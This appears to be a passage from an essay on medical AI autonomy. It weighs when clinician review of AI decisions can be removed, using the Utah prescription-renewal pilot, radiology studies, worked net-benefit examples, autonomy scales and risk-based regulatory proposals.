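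Of the six interventions, explicit override conditions would affect AI autonomy most directly. They would require a person to step in whenever a decision crossed a set threshold, such as being high-risk or irreversible. The agent would therefore no longer make the cancer decision. The proposal does not specify how much risk is too much, and the person who steps in could be a practitioner, the patient or the patient's representative. An override by the patient would protect self-determination but would not provide a second medical opinion.

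Regulatory sandboxes, such as Utah's prescribing pilots, are time-limited trials in real clinics under a regulator's supervision. They could also change how much autonomy a system gets, but only if the regulator will extend or withdraw permission depending on the results. Likewise, the proposed international collection of ethical test cases would affect autonomy only if regulators acted on the scores. Bisson and colleagues want national regulators to enforce testing on it, but they set no pass mark, so regulators would have no threshold for deciding how much autonomy a score justifies.

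The other three interventions do not change the agent's level of autonomy. An ethical reasoning module would discuss each decision with the agent and keep a record that others could audit. Patient preference profiles would give the agent advance directives and answers to surveys about values. Both might change which treatment the agent chooses, and a profile could matter a great deal to the cancer patient, but the agent would still make the choice. New tools and training would help hospital ethics committees examine the agent's decisions. A committee that found a pattern of bad decisions could press for tighter limits, though the proposal gives it no explicit power to impose them.

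### Prescription renewal under each principle

**Beneficence.** Utah defends its pilot first by pointing to people who run out of their medicine. Utah Policy's *Utah and Doctronic announce groundbreaking partnership for AI prescription medication renewals* reports that renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, so even a small reduction in delay could help many people. But a renewal also gives a doctor a chance to notice that the patient now needs a different dose or no drug at all, and the AI is not allowed to change doses. How strongly this supports prior review depends on what the reviewer does, because a physician who only reads the chatbot's exchange with the patient may miss what an examination would have revealed.

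**Non-maleficence.** Prior review can stop a dangerous renewal, but a patient whose blood-pressure tablets run out during the wait may also be harmed. Some people would call this a failure to help, which belongs under beneficence, rather than a harm that someone caused. The workshop participants counted it as harm. If a regulator thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, this classification could decide whether they require prior review.

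**Self-determination.** Removing the physician's check lets people renew a drug they already take without fitting around a doctor's schedule. The Utah Department of Commerce's (2026) agreement with Doctronic requires the company to identify itself and tell patients they are dealing with generative AI before the chatbot proceeds with a request. Patients who know this can make a real choice. But they now have to ask if they want a doctor's opinion on whether to continue the drug, and they may not realise there is anything to ask about.

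**Justice.** *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* presents the pilot as a response to provider shortages and cost. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, Medical Economics reported. A cheap service that needs no appointment could help people who struggle to see a doctor, but it would be unfair if their care went unchecked while others kept their physicians. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) adds that a tool can reduce average harm and still make outcomes worse for a minority. A good overall safety record would therefore not be enough to show that a tool is fair.

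### The missing ranking

Since every principle can support either side, critics say that the framework lists considerations without ranking them. The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert made the best-known version of this criticism in 1990. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* (2025) extends it to AI and quotes their description of the principles as "merely names for a collection of sometimes superficially related matters for consideration".

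Tomlinson (1998), in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, examines whether the textbook itself gives reasons for ranking one norm above another. Beauchamp and Childress describe a physician who breaks a promise to take her son to the library because a patient's life is in danger, which they call a good and sufficient reason. Tomlinson replies that the danger explains the broken promise only if saving a life already outweighs keeping a promise. Nobody disputes that it does, so nobody notices the missing step. In a controversial case, the same argument would only assert its conclusion. He also argues that the textbook's conditions for overriding a norm help people reduce a conflict but do not tell them which side should prevail in the conflict that remains.

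The Utah pilot supports this, although the conditions are more useful than his criticism might suggest. Suppose the state wants to drop prior review of renewals for blood-pressure tablets so that fewer patients run out. The change must have a realistic prospect of achieving that aim, so the early lack of robust evidence of benefit is a serious objection. Regulators would also have to consider alternatives, such as having a doctor look at each renewal the next day, and could begin with the safest drugs and the shortest supplies. These requirements rule out many bad arrangements. But if some dangerous renewals would still get through, regulators cannot use the conditions to determine how many are acceptable in order to spare other patients a delay.

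Applied this way, the framework favours autonomous retinal screening where specialists are scarce, provided the system is accurate for all the groups it serves and patients can get treatment. It allows prescription renewals without prior review only for drugs where a later check could still correct an error, and only once there is evidence that patients benefit. It rejects unsupervised dosing in septic shock for now, because nobody has shown a realistic prospect of benefit and a mistake may be irreversible.

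The limits of the four principles are clearest when a policy needs a specific number. Physicians must review Doctronic's first 250 renewals in each drug class, according to Medical Economics. In Nolla Health's acne pilot, review before treatment gives way to review afterward after only 100 patients, even though the AI starts new treatments rather than renewing existing ones. Acne creams are safer than many drugs for chronic disease, which may justify the lower number, but nobody could derive either number from the four principles.

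Beauchamp replies that no system of rules could foresee every conflict or resolve it mechanically, so Clouser and Gert's rules would also need judgement. The British medical ethicist Raanan Gillon accepts that the principles "do not provide ordered rules" but values them as a shared moral language. Another good reason to avoid a fixed ranking is that a doctor's check can reasonably come before speed in a routine renewal but not always in septic shock.

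The weights of the four principles vary with context, but two people who agree on all the facts of a case can still weigh them differently. Shea (2020) argues in *Forty Years of the Four Principles* that settling such disagreements requires a theory of what is good for people, because an obligation is only as weighty as the goods and evils at stake. For prescription renewals, such a theory would have to establish whether a doctor's attention is good for a patient in itself or only because it catches errors. Beauchamp and Childress leave questions like this open so that people with different moral theories can share their framework. Adding the theory Shea calls for would let the framework settle more disagreements, but would probably make it less widely acceptable.

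### Integrating the principles

In *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, Salloch and Eriksen (2024) reject weighing as a model altogether. They draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who develops ideas from Immanuel Kant and argues that there is "no metric" for trading one kind of norm against another. For example, a doctor's excellence at obtaining consent does not make up for poor treatment. On this view, good judgement means looking for an action that satisfies all the principles together, much as several equations can determine an answer that none of them determines alone.

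Each principle helps to define what the others require. For example, Salloch and Eriksen suggest that a patient may need only a simple explanation of an AI system, such as that it finds patterns in data that experts have labelled. A highly accurate but opaque system might be explainable in this sense, in which case there would be no need to trade accuracy for explainability. The two are often thought to conflict because people assume that an explanation must trace how the AI reached its output.

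Salloch and Eriksen also want patients to reason alongside their doctors, not only state preferences. A doctor who has to explain to a patient why they are following the AI may think harder about whether to follow it, which could reduce automation bias. This is plausible, but they offer no direct test of it. It also requires a doctor in the conversation. Their article is about decision-support systems, and a patient who renews a prescription through a chatbot may have nobody to reason with unless they ask for a human.

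For prescription renewals, integration would mean designing a service that is quick, safe and open about its use of AI, and that lets patients switch easily to a doctor. Beauchamp's specification can do much the same, as his disclosure rule for physician-researchers shows, so the two approaches are more alike than the contrast between integrating and weighing suggests. Neither approach gives physicians more time, so if they can't both review every renewal and see all their other patients, someone still has to choose which to give up.

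Salloch and Eriksen accept that some conflicts will remain. Doctors and managers may favour an opaque system for its efficiency and reliability, while patients object to decisions they cannot follow. In such cases, Salloch and Eriksen support institutional deliberation that includes patients or their advocates, health workers and administrators. By that standard, even if the renewals prove safe, the chair of Utah's medical licensing board had a legitimate complaint when he said officials had given the board no say.

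## The argument from benefit for removing human review

A committee of patients, doctors and administrators would still need a way to judge when a clinician's check is worth its cost. One method is to compare the good that the check does with the good that it prevents:

1. Requiring a clinician to review an AI's decisions has an opportunity cost, which is the care that the reviewer's time and the service's money could otherwise have provided.
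2. Patients bear that cost, by waiting longer or by getting no care.
3. A requirement is unjustified where it prevents more good than it protects.
4. In some services, requiring review prevents more good than it protects.

It follows that the requirement is unjustified in those services.

Human review can take a lot of time away from other patients, as British radiology shows. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, which argues for AI triage of screening images, notes that only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show disease. Radiologists therefore spend most of their reading time on normal images. But removing human review benefits patients only if the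 hospital uses the freed time for other patients rather than saving money by cutting radiologists' posts.

The third premise is moral, and anyone who thinks patients have a right to a human decision will reject it. The fourth is factual, and Emanuel and Baker-Butler defend it in their reply to Wachter. They compare keeping physicians in the loop to choosing human drivers with automatic safety features over self-driving cars, a choice they say would kill 70% more people. Their argument requires AI to be more accurate alone than with a doctor. The argument from opportunity cost does not require this, because a slightly less accurate service may still do more good if it reaches many more people.

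### The criteria and the spinal scan

*When can we Kick (Some) Humans “Out of the Loop”?* (Muyskens, Ma et al., 2024) sets out the best-known criteria for removing human review. It argues that removing the human is permissible, and even desirable, when all four conditions are met. The AI must make no more errors than human experts at the same task, and an error must pose little risk to patients. Automation must greatly improve wellbeing through speed, accuracy or lower cost. Finally, the task must not be "essentially or importantly human".

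The last condition is the least developed. It appears in the paper's abstract but not in its numbered list of criteria, and the authors say little more about it than that measuring scans is mundane and repetitive. The physicians Parsons and Rodman say more specifically that AI cannot take over weighing a patient's individual circumstances, accepting risk or taking responsibility for the outcome, however accurate it becomes, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). By that standard, a machine may measure a spine but not decide whether to operate. Prescription renewal is harder to classify, because only some renewals require that kind of judgement.

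Muyskens and colleagues base their argument on lumbar spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spaces around the nerves in the lower back. It can be disabling but is not life-threatening. A team in Singapore that included one of the authors developed Spine AI, which measures the narrowing on an MRI scan, grades its severity and highlights the regions it used. In a trial, it performed about as well as specialist radiologists.

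With Spine AI's help, radiologists could cut the time to report a scan from about ten minutes to three. Singapore performs about 67,000 of these scans a year, so the estimated saving is some 7,800 hours, worth up to 780,000 Singapore dollars. But this estimate assumes that a radiologist still checks every scan. Removing the radiologist would save only the remaining three minutes per scan, or about 3,350 hours a year, so most of the benefit is available with human review in place. The case for removing review is stronger in poor countries, where some scans wait months and others go unread. Muyskens and colleagues argue that the choice there may be between a machine's reading and none.

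They consider errors low-risk because the patient sees a clinician before and after the scan. The AI would work alone only on the steps between the scan and the diagnosis. A surgeon would still compare the results with the patient's symptoms before recommending an operation, so a false alarm is more likely to lead to another scan than to needless surgery. The authors say less about missed stenosis, which the surgeon might catch by looking at the images and noticing that the AI's grade did not fit the symptoms.

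These clinicians make the proposal safer but also less radical. Spine AI would still be assistive without the radiologist, because a surgeon must consider the measurements before anything happens to the patient. Muyskens and colleagues accept that they are removing only some humans from one loop. Their case therefore gives little support to renewing prescriptions without prior review, where no doctor considers the AI's output before it affects the patient.

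Nakamura, Sonoda and colleagues (2024), a group of Japanese radiologists and AI researchers, gave the most direct reply in *It is Not Time to Kick Out Radiologists*. They point out that about 5% of lumbar MRI scans show something important outside the spine, such as a lung tumour or a bulging aorta. A radiologist would alert the referring doctor, but Spine AI only measures spines. At three minutes a scan, a radiologist reads 20 scans in an hour, and on average one of them has such a finding. An hour of a radiologist's time costs about 100 dollars in Singapore, which is a small price for catching a possible cancer, provided three minutes is long enough to look over the whole image.

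So a fair test of accuracy has to cover everything the reviewer does, including work that nobody requested. Nakamura and colleagues wrote that no AI had this breadth, but newer systems that draft complete reports have narrowed the gap. In one large study of chest X-rays, readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, according to *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. Quality varies greatly between products, however, so a good result for one system doesn't justify ending review of another. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI and Chest X-Rays* describes a comparison of four generative models in which the share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67%.

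### A worked example

Suppose that 500 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease. A service in which clinicians review every result reaches 40% of the population. Among the people it tests, it detects 92% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those without it (its specificity). An autonomous service reaches 80% of the population, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the disease is equally common among the people each service reaches.

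The reviewed service tests 4,000 people, finds 184 of the 200 cases among them and raises 190 false alarms. The autonomous service tests 8,000 people, finds 348 of 400 cases and raises 760 false alarms. It is less accurate per person but finds 164 more cases. If the reviewed service performs as well as human experts, the autonomous one fails the accuracy criterion of Muyskens and colleagues, even though it may do more good.

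Whether the autonomous service has the greater net benefit depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Let f be the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of finding one case. The net benefit of the reviewed service is then 184 − 190f, and that of the autonomous service is 348 − 760f. The two are equal when f is 164/570, or about 0.29. The autonomous service is therefore better if the harm of four false alarms is no greater than the benefit of finding one case, but worse if the harm of three equals that benefit.

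If a false alarm means an afternoon at an eye clinic, f might be 0.05, and the autonomous service scores 310 to the reviewed service's 174.5. If it leads to a dangerous biopsy, f might be 0.5, and the reviewed service scores 89 while the autonomous one scores −32, which is worse than no testing at all. False alarms also take specialists' time. The autonomous service refers 1,108 people for further care, compared with 374 for the reviewed service, and if specialists cannot see them all, some of the extra cases it finds will go untreated.

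The verdict also depends on the comparator, meaning the arrangement that would exist if the autonomous service did not.

| Service | People tested | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewed, reaching 40% | 4,000 | 184 | 190 |
| Autonomous, reaching 80% | 8,000 | 348 | 760 |
| Reviewed for 40%, autonomous for another 40% | 8,000 | 358 | 570 |
| Reviewed, reaching 80% | 8,000 | 368 | 380 |

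The autonomous service is better than no service as long as f is below about 0.46. But a reviewed service with the same reach would find more cases and raise half as many false alarms, so it would be better than the autonomous one at any value of f. Nakamura and colleagues make this objection when they call teleradiology, in which radiologists read scans remotely, a far better choice for countries that lack radiologists. If they are right, comparing the autonomous service with unread scans overstates its benefit. However, they do not show that enough remote radiologists are available, and British hospitals' backlogs keep growing even as they send more scans to outside readers.

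A mixed service is often more realistic. If the reviewers keep their 4,000 patients and the AI alone tests another 4,000 people who would otherwise go untested, the service finds ten more cases than a fully autonomous one, with 190 fewer false alarms. In this example, a shortage of reviewers justifies autonomy for people who would otherwise go without testing, but it justifies taking reviewers away from patients who already have them only if those reviewers could do enough good elsewhere to make up the difference. The two groups would get care of different quality, which raises a separate question of fairness.

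### Rare catastrophes and repeated faults

A regulator who compares only how many abnormal X-rays an AI tool and radiologists miss can overlook a difference in how serious those misses are. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) compared a commercial AI tool with radiologists' reports on 1,961 chest X-rays from four Danish hospitals. When set to detect 87.2% of abnormal X-rays, the same share as the reports, the tool missed critical findings, those that would call for urgent action or explicit follow-up, on 2.2% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports.

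In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists interpreting an X-ray in light of the patient's clinical situation, which the AI does not do. At a more cautious setting, where the tool caught at least 95.4% of abnormal X-rays, it made no more critical misses than the reports did. Even at 98%, it could have cleared more than half of the normal X-rays without a radiologist. The study was retrospective and a single radiologist graded the severity of the misses, so the result needs confirmation in live use. But it suggests that designers can reduce severe errors and keep much of the benefit.

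This works only for errors that happen often enough to measure. If 1,000 patients use a system without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, there would be about 24 catastrophes among the 8,000 people in the worked example. They would cancel the benefit of the 164 extra cases if each were about seven times as bad as a missed case. Rare errors are also hard to avoid when a system is used on many patients. One interviewee told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that if AI wrote patients' histories straight into their permanent records, "terrible mistakes" would follow once the numbers were large enough.

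Defenders of AI autonomy can reply that catastrophes also happen when people wait for a reviewer or never get a test, and that nobody knows how often rare errors occur under human review either. This reply is fair, so uncertainty can justify larger trials and a limited launch, but not requiring review forever.

A fault in a shared system can also affect every patient in the same way. Suppose that each of 100 clinics has a 1% chance per year of a fault that harms ten patients. If the faults are independent, they harm ten patients in an average year, and it is practically impossible for all the clinics to fail in the same year. If the clinics all use one system with the same 1% chance of failure, the average is still ten, but in about one year in a hundred the fault harms 1,000 patients at once. A simple sum of benefits and harms is the same for both arrangements, but the shared system is worse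 if 1,000 injured patients overwhelm the hospitals treating them, or if the failure drives people away from screening for years.

Even well-made software can develop such faults. Nakamura and colleagues describe dataset shift, in which the images a system receives begin to differ from those it was trained on, perhaps because a hospital has bought a new scanner. Suppose this cuts the autonomous service's sensitivity from 87% to 50%. It would still find 200 cases, 16 more than the smaller reviewed service, but it would wrongly reassure 200 people with the disease instead of 52. Some of them might then ignore their symptoms.

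The harm from a shared fault depends on how soon somebody notices it. In AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, the radiologist Warren Gefter said that autonomous AI would need reliable, continuous detection of such drift, and that this does not exist. Checking a sample is an imperfect substitute. A random 2% of the 8,000 tests would include only about eight people with the disease. The AI would normally miss one of them and would miss four after the fault, a difference that could easily be chance. Checking every case would reveal the problem sooner, but only if reviewers did not defer to the AI. However, engineers can correct a fault in a shared system for every patient at once, whereas retraining 100 doctors would take longer.

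### Disputed weights and unreviewed harm

Even with perfect data, people may disagree about f. Those who gain from the autonomous service are mostly not those who suffer its false alarms, so f is partly a judgement about how much one person should bear for another's benefit. A company or regulator that chooses f without consulting others makes that judgement for everyone. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, argue that patients should be involved during a system's design, because feedback after launch comes too late to correct the value judgements built into its thresholds.

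A regulator who keeps review to maximise benefit is also making an assumption about the weights. In the worked example, choosing the smaller reviewed service over the autonomous one would mean assuming that f is above 0.29. Disagreement about the weights is therefore no reason to favour review by default. The disagreement matters less when everyone's estimate of f falls on the same side of the threshold, as might happen if a false alarm meant only a second photograph of the eye.

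Another objection is that being harmed by a machine nobody checked is a wrong in addition to the injury. Emanuel told Southwick that people forgive "death by human" more readily than death by machine, but that doesn't show that they are right to. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argues that AI systems are not proper objects of trust on any familiar account of trust. If so, a patient who must depend on an AI instead of a doctor loses a relationship of trust, however accurate the AI may be.

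Muyskens and colleagues reply that patients rarely meet the radiologist who reads their scan, and that the surgeon they do meet remains responsible for them. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues suggest that a tool needs only to be reliable, while trust should be placed in the people who develop and use it. These replies work well for image reading but are less convincing for a prescription chatbot, which may replace a doctor the patient would have spoken to.

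Even if unreviewed harm is a distinct wrong, it has to be weighed against the claims of people who would otherwise go without care. In the worked example, the reviewed service leaves 300 people with the disease untested, and the autonomous one leaves 100. It would be hard to tell the 200 people who miss out because of review that they went without a test so that nobody would suffer a machine's unchecked mistake. The objection can outweigh a small benefit, but it should not rule out autonomy however large the benefit is.

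*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, defends a safeguard that would use reviewers' time only in contested cases. It would let a patient or clinician demand human review before an AI's output takes effect, and would forbid any system without this option, however well it performs. But where the nearest clinician is days away, the option may be of little use, and an absolute rule could deny people a test that most of them would have accepted.

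### Low risk and high-stakes care

Muyskens and colleagues present their criteria as sufficient for removing human review, but they do not say that each one is necessary. If the low-risk criterion were necessary, it would rule out autonomy wherever an error could kill or permanently injure someone. Yet they cite a trial in Hong Kong in which AI looked for bleeding inside the skull with no human check. That task is much riskier than measuring a spine, and they think the higher stakes make automation more urgent.

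Whether a large benefit can make up for high risk depends on the care the patient would get without the AI. If nobody else would read a patient's head scan that night, an AI that misses a bleed adds little risk despite the high stakes, provided that staff do not treat its result as an all-clear. If a radiologist would have read the scan within the hour, the same mistake could be fatal.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) rejects this kind of trade. It treats human authority over high-stakes diagnosis as an ethical commitment, so it holds that AI should support expert judgement and not replace it. In its main example, the reading of bone-marrow samples, pathologists are busy but available. The commitment is much harder to defend where keeping it would leave patients with no diagnosis.

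Low-risk uses are still preferable because estimates of accuracy and benefit can be wrong, and a slowly progressing disease leaves time to discover the error. A large benefit can therefore justify removing human review even when the risk is not low, but only when the evidence for that benefit is strong and the realistic alternative is worse.

This argument justifies autonomous retinal screening where people would otherwise go unscreened, but not where a reviewed service could reach them just as well. It justifies renewing prescriptions without review only for drugs where the review does more harm, through delay and lost access, than it prevents. Utah's pilot has not yet shown that this is the case. In septic shock, intensive-care staff are already at the bedside, so removing the need for their approval would reach no new patients. It could help only through faster or better dosing, which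 nobody has yet demonstrated.

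## Graded autonomy: matching the level to the risk

Weighing benefits against harms has to be done separately for each service, and it requires figures that a hospital may not have when it installs a system. Graded autonomy is a more general approach. Regulators or designers place each system on a scale, from software that only advises to software that acts unsupervised, and permit the higher levels only for tasks that are safe enough. The car industry uses similar scales, which run from no automation to driverless vehicles.

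### Scales of autonomy

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak adapted the idea to medicine in a 2020 comment in The Lancet Digital Health. Developers and regulators usually called medical AI either assistive or fully autonomous, which the three thought too coarse. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a summary on their research group's website, describes their alternative as a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation.

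In their model, the risk of autonomy depends on who watches for medical events and responds to them, who is available to take over, and how specific the system's medical field, health service and patient population are. A system for one disease in one kind of clinic is easier to test than one meant for any patient anywhere. At the top level, a system works alone in any medical setting. They doubted that anyone could achieve this safely in the near term, because each new field and population would need its own clinical evaluation.

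*Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) defines five levels of autonomy and illustrates them with drug dosing.

| Level | What happens to the dose | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clinicians set it without AI | Human |
| 1 | Clinicians can see the AI's recommendation and may ignore it | Human |
| 2 | The AI changes it while doctors continually check | Human |
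| 3 | The AI changes it without continuous oversight and can call for help when uncertain | AI |
| 4 | The AI changes it with no human backup | AI |

The largest step is from level 2 to level 3, where the doctor stops monitoring the AI. The AI must then recognise the situations it cannot handle, and somebody must be able to respond soon enough. Festor and colleagues give the example of ventilators that adapt to a patient's condition to speed up weaning. In 2021 they considered level 4 unrealistic for drug dosing and questioned whether it would ever be desirable in healthcare. They also assign responsibility at levels 3 and 4 to the AI. An AI cannot compensate a patient or lose a licence, so the law has to hold somebody else responsible for harm.

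This scale omits some common arrangements. One is review before the AI acts, as in the first phase of Utah's Doctronic pilot. This fits neither level 1, where the clinician is free to ignore the AI, nor level 2, where the AI has already acted. The scale also omits retrospective review.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent scale for AI agents that work mainly with medical images. Its three levels are assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous. An assisted agent answers queries or fills in a draft report. A cooperative agent breaks a task into steps and uses other software to complete them, but a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. A fully autonomous agent runs the whole process, from checking image quality to diagnosis, reporting and booking the follow-up, and calls on a person only in exceptional cases.

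Zhu and colleagues write that no current system fully reaches the third level. Autonomous retinal screening has been in use for years, but it performs only part of the work that level requires. The third level therefore combines how much of the work a system does with how little a human checks it. A narrow image reader can operate with very little human checking while doing only a small part of the work.

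*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the tasks with the agent, and a consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver is involved only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

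Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. A more accurate system therefore need not have more freedom. They also warn that the people approving an agent's actions may stop paying attention and approve everything, which would give the agent more autonomy in practice than its assigned level.

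Their scale works less well for medicine, because they define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In Utah, that is the patient. If the state removed the physician's check on renewals, the chatbot would stay at the same level because the patient's role would not change. The user can also be another AI agent, so an approval need not come from a human.

### From a level to a permission

Two systems can have the same level of autonomy but carry very different risks. Festor and colleagues compare an AI that mows a lawn badly with one that fails to keep a car in its lane. A level describes how people and a machine divide the work, and deciding whether that division is acceptable requires a separate rule.

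Proposals to certify or test systems by level don't supply this rule. Feng and colleagues suggest that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. To get one, the developer must show that the agent stays at or below that level. A certificate could confirm that a dosing agent always asks a doctor before acting, but the test for it would not measure whether asking makes patients safer. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should test at each of four levels, such as the safe use of software tools at the highest. Even at that level, an agent only drafts an order and queues it for a clinician to sign, so the scheme has no test for an agent that sends the order itself.

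A rule for permission can start from a single decision. Let p be the chance of a harmful error and s its severity. Let n be the chance that somebody notices the error in time to act, and v the share of the harm that they can then prevent or reverse. The expected harm that remains is:

p × s × (1 − nv)

Suppose an AI that renews prescriptions and an AI that sets vasopressor doses make harmful errors at the same rate. A pharmacist or later reviewer notices 60% of the bad renewals in time and can prevent 90% of the harm from those, so 46% of the original harm remains. Staff with a bedside monitor notice 90% of the bad vasopressor doses but can prevent only 30% of the harm from those, so 73% remains. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why close observation is a poor substitute for approval beforehand when an error causes harm quickly. Vasopressor errors are also more severe, which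 widens the gap further.

The broader an AI system's task, the harder it is to estimate how likely the system is to make an error. Developers can test a system that measures one feature of a scan on most of the kinds of cases it will encounter, but they cannot do this for an assistant that diagnoses, prescribes and allocates beds. A low error rate in testing is therefore weaker evidence that the assistant's next decision will be correct.

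The number of patients matters because a fault can affect many of them before anyone stops it. If an AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a day and a doctor reviews a sample once a week, a fault that makes 0.5% of renewals dangerous could affect 35 people before the first review. A faulty dosing system in a 20-bed intensive care unit could harm at most 20 patients at a time. A task with a low risk for each patient may therefore need more frequent monitoring than a riskier task with few patients.

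These inputs lead to a rule that permits a level of autonomy if it meets two conditions. Its expected harm, including any harm from waiting or going without care, must be no greater than under a stricter arrangement that is actually available. The severity of the worst fault likely to escape notice must also stay within a limit the regulator has set in advance. People will still disagree about how to rate severity and where to put the limit.

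### Two risk-based proposals

*When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, by Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, bioethicists linked to the University of Oxford, gives hospitals a procedure for making this kind of judgement. Staff first check that there is a reasonable scientific case for using the system. They then look for ways it could fail in practice, such as incompatible equipment or training data that leave out some patients. After that, they rate its harms and benefits and put the system in one of three categories.

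| Risk category | Oversight | Evidence to collect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (standard use) | Little human oversight, with regular monitoring | Surveillance after launch | Writing discharge summaries |
| Moderate (innovative use) | Human in the loop and approval by a research ethics committee | Comparison with existing care, such as a randomised trial | Ranking emergency patients by urgency |
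| High (experimental use) | Human in the loop and approval by a research ethics committee | Early studies of safety and usefulness | Choosing embryos for fertility treatment |

The categories depend on more than the severity of possible harm. Allen and colleagues put AI that selects embryos in the high category and AI that allocates donated livers in the moderate one, although they say mistakes in liver allocation could be a matter of life or death. They define standard use as adding no risk beyond what current practice accepts. The other two categories depend on how far a use departs from that practice and how uncertain its effects are. This is a sensible way to compare a new system with the care it replaces, but it means that a dangerous task can count as minimal-risk if it is already as dangerous when doctors do it.

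Staff rate a harm by multiplying its probability, its magnitude and the uncertainty of those estimates. Uncertainty is 1 divided by confidence, which runs from 0 to 1, so halving the confidence doubles the risk. This is reasonably cautious for harms, but Allen and colleagues use the same formula for benefits, so weak evidence also makes a benefit look larger.

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a harm of size 50, and staff have a confidence of 0.5 in that estimate. It also has a 20% chance of producing a benefit of size 5, with a confidence of 0.25. The formula divides both expected values by confidence, giving a risk of 1 and a benefit of 4, so the benefit outweighs the risk. Hospitals that use the procedure should instead multiply the expected benefit by confidence, which in this case would give 0.25 and lead staff to reject the system.

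Allen and colleagues deliberately set no numerical boundaries between the categories, and they leave the clinicians introducing the system to weigh its risks and benefits through discussion. Two hospitals could therefore reach different verdicts on the same product. Allen and colleagues also require a human in the loop for every moderate-risk or high-risk use, on the assumption that review makes such uses safer. They include no separate step for estimating the harm caused by waiting for the review.

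*The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) divides intensive-care AI into five "paradigms", mainly by how many tasks a system does and for how many patients. The simplest systems do one task for one patient, such as warning that blood pressure is about to fall. Systems in the second paradigm do one task across many patients, those in the third do many tasks for one patient, and those in the fourth do many tasks for many patients. In the fifth, an AI coordinates other devices and software across the whole unit. Freyer and colleagues found no approved devices in the last three paradigms.

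Counting how many patients an AI's output affects reveals a risk that the simpler scales miss. An AI that ranks everyone in the unit by their chance of deteriorating does not recommend treatments, but moving one patient up the list moves another down, and that patient may wait longer for a doctor.

Freyer and colleagues write that oversight should increase with capability, yet the human role they describe shrinks as systems become broader. A clinician approves the output of the narrow systems, people mostly watch the broader ones, and the coordinating AI might operate beyond human oversight. The practical reason is that nobody could approve every action of a system that runs a whole unit. But being hard to check does not make a system safe to leave unchecked, and under a risk-based rule it would count against deploying the system at all.

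Their main suggestion for closing this gap is to have a second AI supervise the first, with records that people can audit and a way for humans to intervene. The second AI could work faster and at a larger scale than any doctor. However, two systems built on similar models may make the same mistakes, so a regulator would need evidence that the supervisor catches the first AI's errors.

### Septic shock

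Septic shock is difficult for any rule that matches human control to risk, because a wrong dose and a late one can both kill. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Doctors traditionally aim to keep average arterial pressure above 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), but a single target does not suit every patient, and specialists still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

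Suppose an AI's dosing decisions are harmful 2% of the time, and a doctor's review cuts this to 1%. The review takes ten minutes, and each minute of delay adds 0.2 percentage points of harm. The delay adds two points, so the total is 3% with review, compared with 2% without it. Review would reduce harm only if it took less than five minutes.

This result depends on treating the two kinds of harm as equally bad. If a harmful dose is more than twice as bad as the harm from delay, the ten-minute review is worthwhile. The result also depends on how much harm each minute of delay causes. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of an early-warning system for sepsis that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not.

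Spread evenly over three hours, that difference is less than 0.02 points a minute, about a tenth of the figure in the example. At that rate, a ten-minute review would add less than 0.2 points and would clearly be worthwhile. This is only a rough guide, because clinicians may have responded faster to some kinds of patient than to others, and the alerts concerned the recognition of sepsis. Once a patient is in shock with collapsing blood pressure, each minute probably matters much more.

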